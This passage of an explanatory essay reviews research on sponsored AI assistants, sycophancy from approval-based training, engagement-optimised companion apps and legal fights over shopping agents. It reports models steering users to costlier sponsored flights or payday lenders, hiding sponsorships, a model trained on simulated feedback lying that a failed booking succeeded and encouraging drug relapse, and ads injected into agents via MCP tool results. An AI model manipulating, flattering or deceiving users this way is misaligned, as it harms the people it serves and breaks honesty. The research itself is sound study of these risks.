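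Placement may matter more in other shops, because someone buying batteries may just take the first pack, while a person choosing a novel for herself has a good reason to look past the first title.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias. Most participants scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of those who got open persuasion reported any bias, but they named the right books 80 per cent of the time.

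### Did people regret their choices?

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants genuinely convinced participants, since people who had given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often.

I find this less convincing than the main result. In every group, most people gave up a book worth $7.40 on average for $1, so they can't have cared much which book they had picked. With about 400 people in each group, the test could also have missed a difference of 6 or 7 points. The result does suggest that the assistants weren't pushing people into choosing books they disliked.

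The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points after neutral chat and by 1.2 points after search, though the drop after search was not statistically significant. Some people evidently minded having been steered by an assistant, but most who had kept their book still wanted it.

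### Faint praise for the other books

Salvi and colleagues also analysed what the assistants wrote. The models almost always praised sponsored books more warmly than the catalogue justified, and they often linked a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. They rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue. They also attached caveats to the unsponsored books, or described them flatly and gave no reason to pick them. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

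Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the two tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A model might have described the other books less warmly to a reader who was already leaning towards the sponsored one. But persuasion was also less effective when it was hidden, and differences in tactics accounted for over half of that drop.

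### What a label adds

Labels and a warning lowered the sponsored share from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may still have an effect, because with groups of this size the true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the two groups took part about two weeks apart. Even with a 12-point reduction, the sponsored share would be much higher with persuasion than with placement.

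Many people who saw the labels seem not to have taken them in. The debriefing reduced the share of people keeping their book by as much in the labelled group as in the groups without labels, even though the labels had already identified the sponsored books. Others may have noticed the labels and reasonably decided that a sponsored book suited them anyway.

The analysis of tactics suggests another explanation. Only the promoted book was labeled, but part of the persuasion was in what the assistant wrote about the other books. A reader who discounted everything it wrote about the promoted book could still have been swayed by its lukewarm descriptions of the others.

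People can also miss a disclosure, as they often do with search advertisements. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people do everyday tasks with a chatbot, such as planning a weekend away. Some versions worked products into their answers, for example by recommending the app MyFitnessPal to someone who wanted a diet and exercise routine. About half of the people shown a disclosure didn't notice any advertising, and only two people clicked on the disclosure. One participant asked the chatbot if it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

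People rated answers with undisclosed advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. When the advertising was disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Their direction still gives companies a reason to make disclosures hard to notice. Search engines had a similar incentive, because vaguer ad labels got more clicks.

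A label might still help by changing where companies put advertisements. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 18,000 human judgements of advertisements placed before, inside or after the same answer. People generally preferred positions that made the advertisement less visible. When the advertisement had a "Sponsored" label, their preferred position moved towards the end of the answer. A company that has to label its advertisements may therefore put them after the answer, where they are easier to separate from it, even if readers pay little attention to the label.

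### Flights at twice the price

Salvi and colleagues ordered their assistants to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a gentler instruction. The system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user writes anything, told each model to act as a flight-booking assistant. It encouraged the model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left the decision to the model. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model chose between two options, of which the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much.

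Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28. A company's choice of model could therefore matter as much to its customers as the instructions it gives the model.

The customer's apparent wealth mattered too. The models recommended the sponsored flight to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues stated the customer's wealth and the commission rate, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

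chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, as in the pairwise ranking method described earlier. α is the model's baseline tendency, and β and γ are the weights on the customer's loss and the company's commission. Suppose α is 1, β is 5 and γ is 0, and the sponsored flight costs $700 more. For a customer with $2,000, the extra cost is 35 per cent of her wealth and the chance is 32 per cent. For a customer with $200,000, the extra cost is 0.35 per cent of her wealth and the chance is 73 per cent.

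*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues, tested an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the company's commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed it by only a few. Someone who mentions a well-paid job therefore gets worse advice and has no way of knowing it, though the pattern might look considerate because an extra $700 hurts a poorer customer more.

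The exact percentages are less dependable than the pattern. Another language model has to classify each reply, and Maier and colleagues found that the choice of classifier made a large difference. For the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o put the sponsored rate at 47 per cent and GPT-4o mini put it at 71 per cent. In an early attempt, a classifier was cut off before giving its verdicts, and the rate came out at 4.7 per cent. I would therefore put little weight on exactly how many models exceeded 50 per cent. The effect of wealth is better supported, because it went in the same direction in all ten of the newer open-weight models tested.

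Wu and colleagues also had customers ask for a particular unsponsored airline. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but in 65 per cent of cases on average, models that mentioned the sponsored flight did not say it was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least willing to recommend the expensive flight, yet it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. How rarely a model recommends a sponsored option is therefore a poor guide to whether it will disclose the sponsorship, and an operator that wants a label to appear would do better to have its own software display it.

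### What users can do about it

Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message and tested each request on the ten open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| Request added to the message | Sponsored rate, open-weight models | Sponsored rate, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
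| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request takes no more than thirty tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. On GPT-4o, an operator's instruction to serve only the customer cut the sponsored rate from 45 to 26 per cent, and the request worked better than that. Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1's rate of recommending the sponsored flight often exceeded 90 per cent, even with a similar instruction.

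The paper's title overstates the table's role. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction produced most of the effect when the researchers tested it without a table. They never tested a table without the instruction. A user can easily name a criterion when two similar flights differ mainly in price, but a reader who wants a good novel has no comparable rule to give the model. The request also worked because the cheaper flight was already in the model's instructions. It couldn't recover an option that the operator had left out.

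Maier and colleagues think the most promising response is to teach people to make such requests. They also expect comparison sites to limit how far sponsored assistants can steer users. The shopbots of the 1990s give some reason to doubt this, since most of them ended up selling places in their own lists.

A sponsored product can do more harm than an expensive flight. Both groups of researchers described a customer in serious financial trouble to models whose prompts promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time, although the prompt asked them to do so only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude recommended them in at most 1 per cent of trials. Maier and colleagues counted promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and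 in all 200 from the two OpenAI models.

Those counts came from a keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promoting them. The researchers checked 30 replies and put the error below 2 per cent, but a sample that small can't rule out an error of nearly 10 per cent. Even with an error that large, the rate would still be very high. They did not try the four requests on payday loans, so we don't know whether asking for alternatives would have helped. Claude's results show that a model can refuse, and the researchers argue that a person in distress is unlikely to shop around and that only the model's safety training can protect her.

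### Steering with a question

An assistant can influence a purchase before it recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, separated asking about preferences from recommending a product. One model asked a simulated shopper a single question about her preferences, and another chose a product based on her answer without knowing which product had a sponsor.

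In one example, headphones A cost $103 and headphones B, the sponsored pair, cost $114. B is much more comfortable, A is much better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both shoppers below truthfully answer comfort, so both get B.

| Shopper | Weight on omitted feature | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery | Value of A | Value of B |
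|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Each product's value is the sum of its scores, multiplied by the shopper's weights, with a little subtracted for the higher price. B is right for the second shopper and wrong for the first, but their conversations are identical. An auditor who read either conversation would find an honest answer and a recommendation that followed from it.

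Across 40 simulated cases, the chooser picked the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after neutral questions and 70 per cent after questions designed to leave out the rival's strength. A model checked 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every final recommendation consistent with the evidence. It detected the slant only when it assessed whether the question had covered the relevant trade-off.

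Merely telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, changed no choices. A gentle hint did sway most of Wu and colleagues' models. The difference may be that in Li's experiment the model making the final choice never saw the hint. Li used invented shoppers and almost identical product comparisons, so the experiment shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often a real shop would use it.

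### Advertisements that reach the agent first

Assistants increasingly search and shop by calling other companies' software, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). That software can put an advertisement in the results it returns. The assistant reads the advertisement and then decides what to tell the user.

In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues searched 101,363 openly accessible MCP services for such advertisements and found evidence of them on 579, or 0.57 per cent (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). The count is a lower bound, because about 160,000 other services required credentials. Most of the advertisements whose origin they could trace were affiliate links, which earn the service's operator a commission if somebody buys. A product with such a link may still have been included in the results on merit.

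Only 9.3 per cent of the advertisements had an explicit "Sponsored" label, and nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Even when an advertisement is labelled, the label reaches the assistant as ordinary text, and the model can leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often models do this. They propose attaching the sponsor's details to each result in a form that the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes.

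Labels may work better on agents than on people. Earlier experiments reviewed by Pouryousef and colleagues found that agents were less likely to select a product labeled "Sponsored". But according to their summary of a September 2026 study by Wadi and Ma, this effect weakened when the system prompt named a booking platform as the agent's principal. An agent that works for its user could therefore use a label that the user would have overlooked, if the advertisement had one.

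### How much applies to ChatGPT?

In most of these experiments, the researchers inserted a commercial instruction into the assistant. OpenAI says payment does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the only audit of its advertisements known to Pouryousef and colleagues found that they appeared below the answer and separate from it. The closest match among Salvi and colleagues' five groups is the one that saw sponsored books first with neutral descriptions, though even those books were among the assistant's own suggestions. The 61.2 per cent figure is better read as an estimate of what could happen if a company let sponsors influence the answer. It suggests that separating advertisements from answers protects users more than labelling them does.

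That estimate could be too high, because people spending hundreds of dollars of their own money would probably resist more than people choosing a free e-book, and they might learn to distrust an assistant that kept steering them. It could also be too low, because a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, while the experiment's sponsored titles were chosen at random.

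OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are labelled conversations that a user can open from an advertisement, so their users seem closer to the group that received a warning along with the persuasion. But in the experiment, one assistant recommended both sponsored and unsponsored books, and the reader had to work out which remarks to discount, whereas a Sponsored Agent represents only the seller. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so 55.5 per cent is a poor guide to how many shoppers it would persuade.

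## Does training on user approval pull assistants towards engagement?

A sponsored assistant steers people because an operator has told it to. An assistant with no sponsor can also learn to tell people what they want to hear if its developer trains it on their approval. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy could be good for business, since people may return more often to an assistant that flatters them.

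### How an assistant learns from approval

A developer first trains a language model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People can't read every answer, so many of the scores come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's judgements.

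People often supply those judgements by choosing the better of two answers. The reward model learns from these choices to score the preferred answers higher, using the same formula that Bayesian personalised ranking applies to pairs of products. When people rate single answers, the reward model can predict the chance of a thumbs-up, much as Facebook predicts the chance of a like.

Developers usually combine several rewards, and the result depends on the weights. Suppose a user asks about spending her savings on a café. The main reward model scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the predicted chances of a thumbs-up are 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs-up prediction has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer wins by 0.95 to 0.90. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.3 to 1.1.

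A recommender can only choose among existing items, but an assistant can write whatever earns the reward. Viewers usually rate a film after watching it, whereas users can give advice a thumbs-up before trying it. Film ratings were a useful check on behaviour, but a thumbs-up for advice may reflect how pleasant it was to read more than how well it works.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*,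 2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. It called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

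OpenAI had some warning, because the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off. They found it too prone to prolonging conversations and too extravagant in its praise. But offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and it let the users' reactions outweigh the testers' doubts.

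Complaints began immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. That version was apparently too flattering as well, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticised "the last couple of" updates in a post. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

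OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let bad behaviour block a release even if A/B tests looked good. These remedies are sensible because they address the decision that went wrong. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. How far that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Counting return visits might not reveal the problem, because the withdrawn update did well on those too.

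### Simulated thumbs and real hearts

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach an assistant to deceive users. The researchers repeatedly trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed, but the user did not see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant lower if it admitted the failure, and the trained assistant began claiming that the booking had succeeded.

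In another setting, users told an assistant acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Only 2 per cent of them responded with approval when it encouraged them. After training, the assistant recognised those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

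Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, but this did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking test, the filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant then tried to talk users out of booking.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but not how many real users reward bad advice.

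Meta has tested approval training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would get a heart emoji. About one reply in a thousand got one. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts, and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

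| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, clearly fell. The assistant also became more cheerful. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

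This is good evidence that approval and engagement can conflict. A company trying to prolong conversations would not want its assistant to keep ending them, and Han and colleagues thought the habit might reduce engagement in the long run.

They had chosen hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. If the share of replies that a new user hearted on her first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she would be active in her second week were 8 per cent higher. That is, for example, the difference between a 40 per cent chance of returning and a chance of about 42 per cent. The correlation doesn't show that hearts cause retention, since people who already like an assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

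### Does flattery bring people back?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher, and rated their likelihood of using the model for similar questions 13 per cent higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

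The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told the critical model to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral model for comparison, so some participants may have liked the flattering one only because the alternative was so harsh. The researchers also asked participants whether they intended to return, but did not observe whether they did.

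The GPT-4o test has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI observed real return visits, but the update changed more than the amount of flattery. Each study partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, so it is reasonable to think flattery brings some people back, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how many.

### Daily use as a target

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to measure ChatGPT's audience. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues, who asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

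In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The message, which four employees described to the reporters, is strong evidence that OpenAI set a target for daily use. It doesn't show that the company planned to reach the target through flattery, since a faster or more accurate assistant could also attract people.

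OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, because someone who gets a good answer in a minute and returns the next day counts as a success. ChatGPT also now suggests breaks during long sessions, which a company trying to maximise time would be unlikely to do. But people can also return for reassurance, and counting visits does not distinguish them from people who return for useful answers.

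OpenAI has sometimes accepted less engagement for the sake of safety. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more often. Some users complained that it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, and users can now choose its personality. This choice respects their wishes, but the people most attached to a flattering assistant may be the most likely to choose one.

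Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway.

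OpenAI and MIT also ran a month-long experiment with 981 people. OpenAI says it was meant to isolate how features such as the assistant's voice and personality affect loneliness and dependence. People who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Still, the result is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that the product is helping someone.

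### Companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Their makers can pursue engagement openly because they are selling long conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this. In the simplest version, a reward model learned to predict whether the user would send another message after each reply. The app then generated several possible replies and sent the one with the highest score.

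In A/B tests, Chai's scoring method made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent. Its training data counted the last reply in every conversation as a failure, so the method penalised goodbyes, which Meta's hearts had rewarded. If a lonely user felt better after a chat and went to bed, the reply that had comforted her would count as a failure.

Meta's approach to its companion characters is closer to Chai's. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say they optimised 15 generations of models directly for engagement, for characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. To select training examples, they also used predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

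Seven of the eight models Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The characters also became much better at following the instructions people had written for them, so users gained some control. A one-week test can show that people enjoy a character, but dependence could take much longer to develop.

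Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back. Being captivating is reasonable for entertainment, but people can also come to rely on a companion chatbot. When Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika ran on OpenAI's technology at the time, and OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to allow it. Some thought it too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to decide. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm had been foreseen.

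### Subscriptions, costs and business customers

Unlike makers of companion apps, providers of general assistants have reasons to resist the pull towards engagement. A subscriber who pays for help with her work may cancel if the help is poor, however pleasant it is. Each answer also uses computing power that the provider pays for, so a subscriber who chats for hours is less profitable than one who pays the same and leaves after a minute.

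The cost of serving extra use discourages companies from encouraging it, but extra use can still be profitable if it keeps people subscribed. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $6 a month to serve, and has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling each month. She stays for ten months on average and brings in $140 after costs. If a chattier assistant costs $2 a month more to run but reduces her chance of cancelling to 8 per cent, she stays for 12.5 months and brings in $150. If it reduces the chance only to 9 per cent, she brings in about $133, less than she did before. On a free plan there is no subscription to prolong, but the company can show another advertisement in each extra conversation.

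Business customers are probably the strongest restraint on the pull towards engagement, because they can often measure results. A company that buys an assistant to write software can check whether the programs work, and it gains nothing when the assistant praises a faulty one. People who use the same developer's assistant at home benefit only if the developer rewards accuracy in both products. They benefit least when they ask for personal advice, since a user who is told she was right in an argument may never find out that she should have apologised.

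## Can users again have agents that answer to them?

A person who doubts that an assistant's developer rewards it for honest advice could use an agent whose goals she sets herself, as Maes hoped in the 1990s. Such an agent would be easier to build now. Maes's email agent had to observe its user handling many messages before it could help, while a language model can follow an instruction like "less national politics, but keep anything about planning decisions in my town" as soon as the user writes it.

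Language models also need less pooled rating data. Collaborative filtering can't recommend a film that nobody has rated, but a language model can read a description of the film and compare it with what the user says she likes. The model still relies on other people, because it learned from text they wrote. But it can be useful to its first user, whereas Maes's music recommender improved only as more people joined.

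Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a computer with enough memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. One with 400 billion takes up about 200 gigabytes, far more memory than most home computers have. An agent that runs on the user's own computer is therefore usually less capable than the best hosted ones.

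Models can also operate ordinary websites by looking at the page and clicking, so developers no longer have to write separate instructions for each shop, as BargainFinder's developers did. This ability led to the most important lawsuit so far over users' agents.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The Assistant can work inside the user's Amazon account and place orders.

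Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, the label that identifies software to a website, because Amazon could have used it to block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and formally demanded that Perplexity stop. In November 2025, Amazon sued under a California computer crime law and the similar federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Facebook had used against Power Ventures.

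Amazon's complaint argued that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is "no less unlawful", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon also said that the agent created security risks and spoiled the tailored shopping experience. Perplexity called this bullying and said that users should be free to choose their own AI. It suggested that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. That is plausible, since PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion. But Amazon may also have good reason to worry about unidentified software in its customers' accounts.

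On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The appeals court put the ban on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla were among the organisations that supported Perplexity's appeal.

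The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. The hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges decided that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the user was accessing Amazon through her own computer. This distinguished the case from Power Ventures. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

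The ruling covers only "access" under the two hacking laws, on the facts before the court, so it doesn't give users a right to use any agent anywhere. In a footnote, the court says that Amazon can still regulate its users through its own terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, a law professor, pointed out that a company that does enough of the work itself could become the one accessing the site, though how much is enough is undefined. An agent that ran entirely on its developer's servers might therefore fare worse under these laws than one in the user's browser.

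Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful agents entering their systems. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December a judge had narrowed that complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court had yet decided the whole case.

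An agent that gains access may still not serve its user's interests. *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that Comet users filed a proposed class action in late November, alleging that the browser had sent their browsing histories to Perplexity even after they opted out. If the allegation is true, Perplexity defended users' right to choose an agent while taking data they had refused to share.

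### Amazon and Meta's agent

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that can shop and book appointments. It uses a real browser, so its visits to Amazon's site look like those of an ordinary customer. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta declined, and on 20 September Amazon began telling Muse's users through pop-ups that the agent violated Amazon's terms.

Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see passwords. Amazon's spokeswoman compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that advertises a restaurant's meals and takes orders for them better than it fits an agent that logs into a customer's existing account. Such an agent is more like a relative who uses the customer's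 password to order for them.

Amazon has few other ways to keep Muse out. A site can use a robots.txt file to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid, but the file has to name those visitors. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the entire site, but Meta had published no name for Muse. Amazon's terms bind the shopper, not Meta, so enforcing them by closing accounts would hurt the shopper more than Meta.

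Little money is at stake so far because people mostly use agents to research products rather than buy them, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026). *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) leaves open whether shoppers want agents at all. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that agents often get prices wrong, though Amazon also builds its own shopping tools. Meta's agent, Muse, is not independent of advertisers either, because what people do with it can influence the ads Meta shows them.

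### Access by invitation, and who pays publishers

Agents can avoid these fights by using a protocol that a site has chosen to support. Under the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced, a shop runs a service that lists what an agent can do, such as search the catalogue or place an order. The agent's model picks an action and the service returns the result. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other, and Microsoft's NLWeb lets people and agents query a website in ordinary language.

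This is more reliable than clicking through pages, but the site controls what the agent sees. Suppose a shop sells 60 kettles and its search service returns ten, with its own brand first. The agent can reorder those ten to suit its user, but it can't recommend the other 50. An open protocol lets any agent connect in the same way, but it doesn't require the shop to show the agent every product.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose giving an agent the same access as the person it represents. Agents would identify themselves in each request and state whom they were acting for and why, and sites would limit how fast agents made requests instead of blocking them. This would answer Amazon's complaint about concealment. But Amazon already bars dozens of agents that identify themselves, so agents would have little reason to do so unless sites agreed, or were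 required by law, not to block them without good cause.

Publishers have a stronger objection to free access, because an agent can read their articles without sending anyone to their sites. Cloudflare, which handles over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and introduced a way for sites to charge them. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that Anthropic's crawler had fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. Crawlers also collect training data, so that ratio is a poor measure of what agents read for particular users.

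Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent owe whatever its user would owe. An agent could read a newspaper its user subscribed to, and free pages would stay free up to a limit. But publishers earn money from free pages by showing people advertisements, which an agent ignores. Suppose a publisher earns one cent from advertising on each visit to a page, and an agent reads ten articles for each of the five questions its user asks every day. Replacing that revenue would cost $15 a month, most of a $20 subscription. A company offering a free assistant would have to get the money elsewhere, probably from advertisers.

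Some publishers have gone to court over copying on a larger scale. Reddit accuses several companies of scraping its content, one of them to sell it to Perplexity for training. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that on 3 December a judge largely refused to release another of the accused companies, Oxylabs, from the suit. The case won't settle what an agent owes for reading one page at its user's request.

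### Choosing who ranks the feed

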